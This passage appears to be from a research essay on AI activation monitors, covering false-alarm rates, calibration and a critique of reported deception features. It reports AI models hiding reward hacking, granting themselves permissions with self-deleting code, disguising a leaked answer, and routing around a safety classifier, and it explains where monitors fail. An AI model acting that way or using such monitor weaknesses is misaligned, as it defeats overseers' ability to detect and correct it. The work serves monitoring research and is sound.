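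An 80% detection rate with 1% false positives is realistic for a good monitor. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on the activations of Beam, a large model from Reflection AI, to detect harmful cybersecurity requests and assistance. At a threshold meant to flag 1% of harmless transcripts, the probe flagged 80.2% of the harmful test transcripts and 0.98% of the harmless ones. About 98.5% of its flags were correct, because 45% of the test transcripts were harmful. If only one in 10,000 had been harmful, about 0.8% of the flags would have been correct.

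A single feature will probably do worse than this probe, which was trained on more than a million labelled passages. Monitors that combine features may be more competitive. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) reports that probes built on SAEs outperformed probes on raw activations, and recommends them when little computing power is available during monitoring.

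The behaviours that worry safety researchers can be even rarer than one in 10,000. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 had worked around safety classifiers or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reports clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts. At one in a million, the feature in the example would raise about 12,500 false alarms for every real case it caught. Both rates cover deployed models and count only the cases that monitoring found. Such behaviour may be more common during training.

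Even so, the feature saves reviewers a lot of reading. At a base rate of one in 10,000, a reviewer would find about one real case per 126 flagged transcripts, compared with one per 10,000 transcripts chosen at random.

### Longer transcripts raise more alarms

Anthropic scored each transcript by a feature's highest activation on any token, and a longer transcript has more chances to contain a high value. Suppose a threshold flags 1% of ordinary transcripts that are 1,000 tokens long. If different stretches of text are roughly independent, a transcript of 10,000 tokens has ten such chances, so the threshold flags 9.6% of transcripts that long, 63% at 100,000 tokens, and almost all at a million. The share flagged grows with transcript length by the same formula as it does with the number of features.

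The stretches may not be independent, though. Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that if each of $n$ tokens or passages raises a false alarm with probability $p$, the probability of at least one false alarm in the transcript can be anywhere from $p$ to $np$ (capped at 1). The error rate per token or passage therefore isn't enough to work out the error rate per transcript.

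Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, measured how prompt length affects probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes on short prompts, then tested them on ordinary coding prompts. They also made very long versions of such prompts by adding code repositories, bringing the average length to more than 900,000 tokens.

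| How the probe combines token scores | Short ordinary prompts flagged | Long ordinary prompts flagged | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of 20 maxima, each over all tokens | 1.12% | 82.14% | 0% |
| Average over all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.13% |
| Highest weighted average over any ten tokens | 0.7% | 1.23% | 3.03% |

Averaging over the whole prompt avoids the extra false alarms, but it misses nearly every attack because a short harmful request barely changes the average. The ten-token average did well on both false alarms and missed attacks, probably because a single token is more likely to score high by accident than ten in a row. Researchers could easily try the same change with SAE features.

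Another solution is to compare each transcript only with ordinary ones of similar length. This keeps the false-alarm rate at 1%, but makes a brief lie in a long transcript harder to catch. In a transcript of 100,000 tokens, each stretch of 1,000 tokens can have only about a 0.01% chance of a false alarm. If the scores followed a bell curve, the threshold would rise from 2.3 sigma for a 1,000-token transcript to 3.7 sigma for this one.

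### Matching the calibration set to the text

The calibration set also has to match the type of text being monitored. Alfano and colleagues chose their thresholds using one mixture of harmless transcripts, then measured how many harmless transcripts from other datasets the probe flagged.

| Harmless transcripts | Flagged at the 1% setting | Flagged at the 5% setting |
|---|---|---|
| Main test set, all sources | 0.98% | 5.44% |
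| Synthetic transcripts | 0.21% | 2.48% |
| Real use | 1.32% | 6.93% |
| Supplied by Gray Swan | 1.75% | 19.30% |
| Supplied by Handshake | 3.61% | 9.64% |
| Ordinary coding sessions | 0.09% | 0.56% |

At the 1% setting, the highest rate is 40 times the lowest, although the 19.30% figure is imprecise, with a standard error of almost nine percentage points. The coding sessions had the lowest rate even though some ran to a million tokens, so content can matter more than length. The thresholds came from harmless transcripts that were deliberately difficult, and most ordinary coding looks much less like an attack than they do.

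A deception monitor with a threshold set on coding transcripts would probably raise many false alarms on role-play, where characters often lie. A threshold set on role-play could be too high to catch lies in coding transcripts.

Gao found a similar mismatch when testing whether a monitor could predict when an AI agent would obey malicious instructions hidden in the data it read. A threshold based on 100 calibration cases was supposed to keep the false alarm rate below 10%, but on new cases the rate was 18.7% (14 out of 75). If the new cases had been like the calibration cases, the chance of that many false alarms would have been only about 0.2%.

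Physicists check for the same problem when they monitor a detector. *Data-quality monitoring of luminosity blocks with ATLAS Open Data* (2026) describes alarms for faulty data from the ATLAS detector. The team set each threshold at about the 99th percentile of scores from clean reference data, which limits false alarms to 1% on average if later clean data resemble the reference data. Because the data were taken weeks apart, the team measured the false-alarm rate on separate clean data instead of relying on that assumption.

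A detection threshold can be too high if the calibration set contains the behaviour that the monitor is supposed to find. Suppose 3% of training transcripts involve reward hacking, the calibration set has the same share, and a feature gives those transcripts the highest scores. A threshold at the 99th percentile will then catch only about a third of the reward hacking, even though the feature separates it perfectly from everything else.

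### How many ordinary transcripts a threshold needs

A threshold based on few transcripts is unreliable. With 1,000 ordinary transcripts, the 99th percentile is roughly the tenth-highest score, and the true false-alarm rate will usually be between 0.5% and 1.7%. With 100 transcripts, the 99th percentile is the highest score, and the true rate could easily be from almost zero to 3.6%.

Gao gives the minimum number needed to be confident that the rate is below some limit $\alpha$. Suppose the threshold is the highest of $m$ scores from independent ordinary transcripts. The true rate can exceed $\alpha$ only if none of the $m$ scores came from the top $\alpha$ of the distribution, which has a probability of at most $(1-\alpha)^m$. Keeping this below $\delta$ requires

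$$m \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}.$$

For 95% confidence, $\delta$ is 0.05. A limit of 5% requires 59 transcripts, a limit of 1% requires 299, and a limit of 0.01% requires about 30,000. A team that monitors 100 features and wants a combined false-alarm rate of 1% needs the 0.01% limit for each feature under a Bonferroni correction.

Near-copies of a transcript also add little to calibration. One of Gao's four tests had only 23 independent cases for calibration, and certifying even a 10% limit on the false-alarm rate takes 29. The procedure therefore set no threshold and raised no alarms, so reporting a false-alarm rate of zero would have been misleading.

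### When the model changes during training

Anthropic trained its SAE on one snapshot from partway through the model's training, but sampled transcripts from various points in that training. The model's activations may change between snapshots, so a feature or threshold that worked on one may work badly on another.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two small models, updated the models and retested the unchanged probes. Duan measured each probe by its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. The AUC fell by 0.05 or more in about 2% of cases after quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely, and in 43% to 54% of cases after fine-tuning, depending on the method. Across all updates, it fell by that much in 57% of cases for probes for personal information and 8%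 of cases for probes related to refusals.

In a smaller test, new probes trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. The updated models still contained the information but represented it along a different direction. Duan could often repair the old probes without labelled data by running the same text through both versions of the model and learning a map from the new activations to the old ones.

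AUC measures only how well a probe ranks examples, so a probe with a high AUC can still have a badly set threshold. If every score rises by the same amount, the ranking stays the same but more ordinary transcripts cross the threshold. If the scores of ordinary transcripts are normally distributed, a rise of one standard deviation increases the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 9%.

A team can recalculate the threshold for each snapshot using new transcripts, which keeps the share flagged near 1%. But this can hide a real change in behaviour, because the threshold also rises if the model becomes more deceptive in general. To distinguish a change in behaviour from a change in how the model represents text, the team can run a fixed set of old transcripts through every snapshot. The text stays the same, so any change in the scores must come from the model's representations.

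Training a model directly on a feature's activations might teach it to avoid activating the feature without changing its behaviour. Anthropic reports that it fixed some of the training problems its monitoring revealed, but never trained directly on the activations.

### Low thresholds for review and high thresholds for action

A low threshold followed by review suits a search for problems in training, where a false alarm costs only some reading time. A high threshold reduces the reading but misses more. Take the feature that catches 80% of real cases with 1% false alarms, and assume that its scores are bell-shaped, with the same spread for real cases and ordinary transcripts. A million transcripts with 100 real cases would give these results:

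| Threshold | Transcripts flagged | Real cases among them |
|---|---|---|
| 1% false alarms | about 10,000 | 80 |
| Half of the flags correct | about 32 | 16 |

Automated review makes the lower threshold practical. If a language model keeps 90% of the real cases and dismisses 99% of the false alarms, a person has to read about 170 transcripts, 72 of them real cases. This assumes that the language model's mistakes are unrelated to the feature's, but a story about a liar could both activate the feature and pass the model's review. The language model will also dismiss some real cases, especially if it discards whole clusters at once, so somebody should read a random sample of what it discards.

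Kramár and colleagues tested a system with two thresholds. It accepts a prompt if the probe's score is low, rejects it if the score is high, and sends everything in between to a language model. Combining a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than Flash alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainties were large. Anthropic has also found that probes work well as the first stage of a two-stage classifier.

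A monitor needs a high threshold when its alarms lead directly to action, such as blocking a response or stopping an agent. At the false-alarm rate of 0.56% that Alfano and colleagues measured on ordinary coding sessions, a service with a million such sessions a day would wrongly interrupt about 5,600 of them. A monitor that ranks examples well can still be useless at a high threshold. One of Gao's monitors had an AUC of 0.92, but at a threshold meant to keep false alarms below 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the malicious instructions.

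The strictest threshold applies to a claim that a particular transcript shows deception because a feature fired on it. A team that runs 100 features over a million transcripts makes 100 million comparisons. Keeping the chance of any false alarm below 5% requires a threshold of about 6.1 sigma for each comparison. By Gao's formula, confirming the false-alarm rate at that threshold would require about six billion ordinary transcripts. No realistic calibration set is that large, so evidence of deception has to come mainly from what the model wrote and did in the transcript.

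## The reported deception and danger features, checked one by one

The best-known claims that an SAE contains features for deception or danger come from a few reports. This section checks whether each result could be due to chance or confounds, and whether the feature's firing is evidence about the model's own intentions. The verdicts are rough estimates based on each team's published figures, not the teams' own findings.

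### What each team searched

Templeton and colleagues reported features in Claude 3 Sonnet for secrecy, biding time, manipulation, internal conflict, biological weapons, unsafe code and "treacherous turns" (behaving well until it is safe to stop). These came from dictionaries of one million and 34 million features on a single middle layer. As evidence, they printed a few excerpts from the 20 texts that most activated each feature and, for some features, an example of steering. They did not report how many candidates they examined before choosing these. They wrote that they had not shown any feature to be useful for safety, only that many plausibly could be.

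OpenAI's search started from a known behaviour called emergent misalignment. A model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad answer, such as incorrect advice about car maintenance, starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause in GPT-4o using an SAE with 2.1 million features. The search had three steps:

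1. Run the same 44 prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning, and keep the 1,000 features whose average activity rose most.
2. Steer the original model with each of these at one fixed strength, and keep the 40 that produced the most misaligned answers.
3. Try 15 strengths for each of the 40, use the highest one that leaves at most 10% of answers incoherent, and keep the ten strongest features.

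The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which activates on quotes from morally questionable characters. Wang and colleagues claim that it controls emergent misalignment and can be used to predict which models will show it.

Researchers on an Anthropic fellowship ran a similar search on two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with 131,072 features per layer. They took the 200 features in each layer whose directions best matched the average change from fine-tuning, then picked ten in each model by inspection, using labels and relevance scores from Claude to help. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, compared four open models before and after fine-tuning. They found that fine-tuning strengthened features related to jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation.

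Another search used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that had been trained to exploit flaws in its reward signal and hide that it was doing so. An independent researcher took 3,573 prompts, each with one response that concealed this objective and one that confessed it, then averaged the activations over each response and compared 65,536 features. The write-up reports that 43 features remained significant after a Bonferroni correction.

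DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, started from the feature labels instead. They put each model in a hidden-role game, at a point where the other players demand to know which side it is on and telling the truth would probably lose it the game. All 38 models they tested lied at least once. The team then took a dictionary of about 16,000 features for a Gemma 2 model and checked whether the features labelled as deception fired during the lies. They also steered Llama 3.3 70B with more than 100 hand-picked features. They concluded that these features neither detected nor prevented lying. In a separate experiment about insider trading, they searched for features without using labels.

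Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview names features that fired during episodes of misbehaviour. Some of these episodes came from the monitoring of training transcripts described earlier. The section on these methods doesn't give the size of the dictionary.

### Which matches could be chance

The concealment study is the easiest to check because it reports p-values. Its significance threshold for 65,536 features was $7.6\times10^{-7}$. The write-up lists five features as examples of those that passed, but one has a p-value of $4.5\times10^{-6}$ and should have failed. The other four pass, and two would also pass the threshold for 34 million features.

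The write-up describes a paired test, which compares the two responses to each prompt, but its published code runs an unpaired one. A paired test is usually more sensitive when the two responses resemble each other, so this error probably made the result weaker.

Only 54 features, including the 43, had p-values below 0.001, fewer than the 65 or so that chance alone should produce among 65,536 unrelated features. Most of the features probably never fired on these responses, or fired too rarely to reach a small p-value. Only 11 features fell between the Bonferroni threshold and 0.001, about as many as chance would produce if roughly 11,000 features had fired often enough to reach a p-value that small. The correction was therefore stricter than it needed to be, and most of the 43 are very unlikely to be flukes.

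With this much data, however, passing says little about how well a feature works. In a paired test, the expected score is $d\sqrt{n}$, where $d$ is the average difference in standard deviations of the paired differences. For $d = 0.1$ and 3,573 independent pairs,

$$Z = 0.1 \times \sqrt{3{,}573} \approx 6.0,$$

which is just above the 5.9 sigma required for 34 million features. The smallest p-value listed, $5\times10^{-30}$, corresponds to a difference of about 0.27 standard deviations in the unpaired test. If the scores were bell-shaped, that feature would be stronger on a random concealing response than on a random confession only about 58% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

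For the persona features, the Bonferroni threshold would be about 5.5 sigma. Wang and colleagues report no p-values for their search, but some of their results allow a rough calculation. The toxic persona feature perfectly separated aligned models from misaligned ones, but there were only 26 fine-tuning datasets, nine with correct answers and 17 with incorrect ones. Models trained on the same dataset are nearly copies of each other, so it is safer to count each dataset once. There are about 3.1 million ways to choose nine datasets out of 26, so an unrelated feature would have about one chance in 3.1 million of separating them perfectly in the right direction. Among 2.1 million features, about 0.7 would do so on average, so the perfect separation is not enough by itself to rule out chance.

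Tests of this one feature on other data provide better evidence. After noticing that it fired on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), Wang and colleagues collected 15,000 jailbreak prompts and 15,000 ordinary ones. They had a language model identify the jailbreaks that ask a model to adopt a persona. The feature separated these from ordinary prompts with an AUC of 0.96 and from other jailbreaks with 0.93. Even with 100 prompts of each kind, 0.93 would be more than ten sigma above chance. The trial factor is close to one because they tested a feature they had already chosen.

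They also steered the original model with the feature and measured how well the steered model predicted the text of the fine-tuning datasets. Its predictions improved on all the datasets of incorrect advice and got worse on almost all the datasets of correct advice. The test covered thousands of responses that had not been used to choose the feature, so the toxic persona feature is very unlikely to be a chance finding.

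The other nine features have less support. Wang and colleagues ranked, steered and scored them on the same 44 prompts, so the reported steering effects are probably somewhat too large. A second ranking, based on the fine-tuning data instead of the 44 prompts, put the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features in the top 75 out of 2.1 million. Two of the ten were not in the top 1,000. But this ranking used the same fine-tuned models, and features that respond to fine-tuning in general would rank highly on any text.

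Large steering effects are also hard to attribute to chance. Vetter and colleagues report that steering with a single feature raised misalignment in aligned models to as much as 62%. If that meant 31 of 50 independent responses, compared with none of 50 without steering, the p-value would be about $5\times10^{-13}$, well below the threshold for 34 million tests. However, answers to the same few questions are not independent. The fellowship team reported significantly less misalignment after removing its ten features from each model, but this result came from only eight questions, with 64 answers to each.

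Nobody can compute a corrected figure for the Claude 3 Sonnet features, because the paper doesn't say how many prompts the team used to pick out each one or how many candidates it rejected. When Templeton and colleagues compared features with another steering method, they used seven examples in which steering with a feature had already worked, and they don't say in how many other cases it had failed.

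When asked to forget a word, Claude 3 Sonnet replied that it had, which is impossible while the word is still in its context. Among the features active just before the reply, Templeton and colleagues found one for internal conflict. When they raised it to twice its usual maximum, the model's reply revealed the word and stated that it couldn't forget it. An average token had fewer than 300 active features, so they had far fewer to search than the whole dictionary. But if 5% of active features would change the reply when strengthened that much, up to 15 could have given a similar result. Strengthening each active feature in turn, and repeating the test with other words, would show whether the internal conflict feature had an unusual effect.

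In the insider-trading experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues ranked 65,536 features by the difference between their average activity on prompts where the model executed an illegal trade and prompts where it refused. If the 149 prompts had split evenly between the two outcomes, a feature would have needed a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations to reach the Bonferroni threshold of 4.8 sigma. Most responses were refusals, so the required difference was larger. The team did not run a significance test. The prompts were also not independent, because they recombined phrases from one library.

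Small samples can also hide real effects. Suppose suppressing a feature reduced lying in the game from 100% of responses to 50%. A single trial would still produce a lie half the time, and three trials would all produce lies one time in eight. DeLeeuw and colleagues don't give the number of trials per feature, so their failure to prevent lying doesn't rule out moderate effects.

The same problem affects the exceptions. One feature, labelled as people falling for deception, made the model lie on prompts where it was otherwise honest. If the model lied on 1% of those prompts anyway, we would expect a search of 100 features to produce one such result by chance. Turning up a feature for articles and linking words in formal declarations made the model confess in the style of a public apology. Suppressing three features together sometimes prevented lying but made the model's output much less coherent.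 These results are worth testing in a larger experiment.

Somebody chose the system card's features after seeing the transcript, which creates a different counting problem. If 100 features fire on each token, an excerpt of 500 tokens contains 50,000 activations. If one in 1,000 of those came from a feature with a label suggesting deception or danger, even an innocent excerpt would contain about 50 to choose from. A fair check would mix excerpts from misbehaviour with ordinary ones and have someone pick out features from each without knowing which was which.

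### Which features track something else

The excerpts for the Claude 3 Sonnet features fit some labels much better than others. Those for biological weapons are about biological weapons, and those for biding time describe people waiting for revenge or for a stronger army. But the excerpts for "influence / manipulation" include advice on staying on your boss's radar and the saying that the way to a man's heart is through his stomach. These are about winning someone's favor, which is often harmless. The "secrecy" excerpts include one about someone who could have donated to a synagogue under a pseudonym.

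The "treacherous turns" excerpts describe a company that changes its plans after a takeover, a platform that adds advertising once it dominates the market, and a prosecutor who breaks a promise after getting a confession. An appendix to the paper describes the same feature as representing people who expose their true goals after a triggering event. That description fits the excerpts, but it suggests an AI waiting to seize control much less than the label "treacherous turns" does. A list of ten features under the heading "Deception and social manipulation" also includes one for empathy and one for text that expresses an opinion.

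The unsafe code feature has the best evidence against a simple confound. Templeton and colleagues trained the SAE only on text, yet the feature also fired on images of people bypassing security measures. Images share no wording with code, so the feature can't depend on particular words. This result also suggests that the label is too narrow, since the feature seems to represent security breaches in general. The team selected the images by hand, however, so the result doesn't show how often the feature fires on unrelated images. Strengthening the feature to five times its maximum made the model write code with a buffer overflow, a common security flaw.

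The confounds in the concealment study are visible in its write-up. The feature with the smallest listed p-value fires on stock phrases such as "As an AI language model". Another feature that passed fires often on responses that begin by praising the question. Evasive answers may well contain more of both, but many honest answers contain them too.

The researcher also ran the same responses through the original Llama model, which had never been trained to conceal anything. If a feature tracked concealment by the trained model, the difference between the two kinds of response should largely disappear in the original model.

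| Feature | Difference in the trained model | Difference in the original model |
|---|---|---|
| 33404 | 0.0168 | about 0 |
| 6725 (stock phrases about being an AI) | 0.0122 | 0.0015 |
| 53054 (praise for the question) | 0.0398 | 0.0200 |
| 57634 (did not pass the correction) | 0.0171 | 0.0283 |

Half of the difference for the praise feature was already there in the original model, so that half came from the wording of the responses. Feature 33404 is the most promising, because its difference appeared only after training. A second control also suggested a link to concealment, since the features didn't separate responses in another dataset, which was about exploiting the reward rather than concealing it. Neither control rules out that the features respond to a habit of style the model picked up along with concealment. The researcher could test for this by removing the stock phrases from the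 concealing responses and adding them to the confessions.

The top features in the insider-trading experiment have labels about quantity fields in structured data, securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades. DeLeeuw and colleagues see these as a sign that the SAE captures meaningful patterns of ethical decision-making. A simpler explanation is that the features respond to the text of the trade itself, which appears in the responses that execute one. The paper's summary describes the experiment as separating deceptive responses from compliant ones, but the team sorted responses by whether the model traded, not by whether it lied.

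Fine-tuning itself may confound the results for the persona features. The fellowship team found that many of its misalignment features also became more active, though usually less so, when it fine-tuned Llama on good medical advice. Any fine-tuning may weaken whatever normally suppresses these features. Wang and colleagues controlled for this by comparing models trained on correct and incorrect answers to the same kinds of question, and the toxic persona feature still distinguished the two groups.

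Most of the other nine features concern sarcasm, satire or fiction, including ones labelled "misc. fiction/narration" and "first person narrative". These features can steer a model towards malicious answers, perhaps because sarcastic advisers and fictional villains say things a helpful assistant wouldn't. Calling them danger features would be misleading, since they would fire constantly on novels and jokes.

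Wang and colleagues found that steering with the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not to more factual errors. When they fine-tuned models on human-written text, some became slightly misaligned and incoherent with little activity in this feature, so a monitor built on it would have missed those cases.

The features in the Mythos Preview system card mostly fired on text that was plainly about their subject. In the credential search described earlier, a feature for security risks and data leaks also fired, more strongly as the model went from inspecting a running process to searching that process's memory. This is consistent with the model recognising a risk, but it could also happen when a user asks for the same commands to debug their own program. Measuring the features on authorised debugging sessions would show how much of their activity comes from the commands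 alone.

### When firing says something about the model

The persona experiments do best at avoiding the usual confusion between a model that is misbehaving and one that is reading about misbehaviour. Wang and colleagues gave the model the same text before and after fine-tuning, so a rise in a feature's activity had to come from a change in the model, not in the text. The fine-tuned models' answers also showed that they were misbehaving.

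This doesn't carry over to single transcripts. The toxic persona feature fires strongly on jailbreak prompts, so a flagged transcript may only show a user trying to make the model misbehave, and the model may have refused. Even comparisons between models can be hard to interpret. The feature became more active in models trained on data that was just 5% incorrect, although those models scored 0% for misalignment. Wang and colleagues call this an early warning because models trained on larger shares of incorrect data did become misaligned. But for someone judging one of the 5% models, it could equally have been a false alarm.

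They also point out that their case was relatively easy because they already knew what the misbehaviour was, could reproduce it without much sampling, and had prompts that brought it out. Researchers looking for a hidden deceptive tendency might have none of these advantages.

In the concealment study, the researcher recorded the model's activations as it read each response without the user's question, so the model wasn't concealing anything at the time. A feature that responds to evasive text written by anybody would have produced the same result. When the researcher included the whole conversation, the differences disappeared. The researcher took this to mean that the signal is in the response, but the shared prompt could also have diluted a small difference in wording. A better test would record activations while the model writes its own answers to questions about its objective.

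In the hidden-roles game, the models produced the lies themselves, but the setting was artificial. DeLeeuw and colleagues assigned the model a secret role and prompted it to play "ruthlessly to win", and they acknowledge that they therefore can't draw conclusions about spontaneous deception. A feature for deceiving a real user might correctly stay inactive when the model is following the rules of a game.

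Some of the features the team expected to fire were also poor candidates. There is no obvious reason why a feature for misinformation in the news or falsehoods in political speeches should respond to a player lying about being a snail, as in one version of the game. The one feature that fired reliably was for secrecy, and it could have been responding to the game's secret roles. The experiment is good evidence that searching labels for "deception" is an unreliable way to find a lie detector. Some feature in the dictionary could still have tracked the lies, because the team checked only a few of about 16,000.

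The steering experiments did include a simple positive control. Suppressing features for bananas stopped the Llama model from mentioning bananas, whereas suppressing deception features didn't stop it from lying. But avoiding a topic is much easier than changing strategy in a game, so the control shows only that the steering tool worked.

Claude 3 Sonnet came closest to real untruthfulness when it said it had forgotten a word, though it may have been repeating what people say when asked to forget something. Strengthening the secrecy feature to five times its maximum activation made the model plan, in its written reasoning, to lie to the user. As with other steering results, this doesn't show that the feature's ordinary activity is a sign of deception, and Templeton and colleagues didn't claim that it was.

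The system card reports two rare episodes in which early versions of Mythos Preview seemed to cover up what they had done. In the first, the model gave itself permissions it wasn't supposed to have, using code that deleted itself after running. According to a comment in the code, the deletion would keep later comparisons between files clean. Features for strategic manipulation and concealment fired during the clean-up. These features may be informative here, because they suggest a different motive from the innocent one given in the comment. But the model had already called its plan "sneaky", and the features may have fired partly because of that.

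In the second episode, the model had been told not to look up the answer to its task, but a database search accidentally showed it the answer. No concerning features were active when the model wrote the search. Once the answer appeared, features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active. Anthropic takes the earlier inactivity as a sign that the mistake was genuine. This comparison within a single transcript is useful, but the inactivity is weak evidence without knowing how often these features activate when a model really is cheating. The features weren't needed to prove the cover-up, because the model wrote that its margin of error should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

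In a third episode, correctly labelled features, taken alone, could wrongly suggest a guilty motive. A safety classifier stopped the model from adding a dangerous setting to a script, and the model then left a place for the user to add it later. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations fired as it wrote this plan. Anthropic also had an earlier version of the model describe the activations in words, and the descriptions suggested that the model considered its workaround legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the act of getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong. These descriptions can include invented details, so that conclusion is uncertain.

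### Do plainly labelled features need correction?

One objection is that this arithmetic is unnecessary when a feature's activating texts obviously match its label. For example, if the top 20 texts all discuss biological weapons, a reader can see what the feature responds to without a p-value.

This is correct for narrow labels. Suppose one text in 10,000 mentions biological weapons. The chance that 20 unrelated texts all do is $10^{-80}$. Multiplying by 34 million features, and by a billion other labels that a reader might have accepted, still gives a probability below $10^{-63}$. Templeton and colleagues also found their features with prompts and then examined them on text they had not used in the search.

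The argument is weaker for looser labels. If one text in ten could pass as an example of "influence", five unrelated excerpts would all pass one time in 100,000, and about 120 of the 12 million live features would match by chance. Reading all 20 texts instead of five would remove this problem, as long as the reader decided in advance what counted as a match.

The top-activating texts show only what a feature responds to most strongly. The "cryptographic keys" feature also had an accurate label, but it didn't explain the model's failures. A researcher who claims only that a feature responds to text about biological weapons can skip the correction for multiple comparisons, but one who claims that a feature separates deceptive transcripts from honest ones needs it, however clear the label is, because they searched many features for that separation.

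### Which finds would survive

| Find | Features searched | Chance | Confound | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet: biological weapons, unsafe code | 34 million; 1 million | Very likely passes, but no corrected figure possible | Mostly passes, though "unsafe code" is too narrow a label | Not shown |
| Claude 3 Sonnet: secrecy, biding time, manipulation, treacherous turns | 1 million for secrecy; 34 million for the rest | No corrected figure possible | Good fit for biding time; the other labels are more sinister than many of the excerpts | Not shown |
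| Claude 3 Sonnet: internal conflict | 1 million, with fewer than 300 active on an average token | No corrected figure possible | Untested on honest dilemmas | Suggestive, from one type of prompt |
| GPT-4o: toxic persona | 2.1 million | Passes on separate data | Passes the comparison with correct training data | Passes for comparing models, fails for single transcripts |
| GPT-4o: the other nine persona features | 2.1 million | No corrected figure possible | Mostly sarcasm and fiction | Weak |
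| Persona features in open models | 131,072 per layer in the fellowship study | Probably passes where steering effects are large | Some also rise after harmless fine-tuning | Similar to GPT-4o |
| Concealment and confession | 65,536 | Most of the 43 pass | Mostly wording; feature 33404 deserves a follow-up | Fails, because the model was only reading |
| *The Secret Agenda*: deception labels | About 16,000 for detection; more than 100 chosen for steering | Too few trials to calculate | Several labels didn't fit the game | Lies told in an assigned role |
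| *The Secret Agenda*: insider trading | 65,536 | No significance test | Fails, because the top features track trading | Not tested |
| Claude Mythos Preview: manipulation, concealment, guilt and others | Not given | No corrected figure possible | Untested on similar authorised work | Supported mainly by what the model wrote and did |
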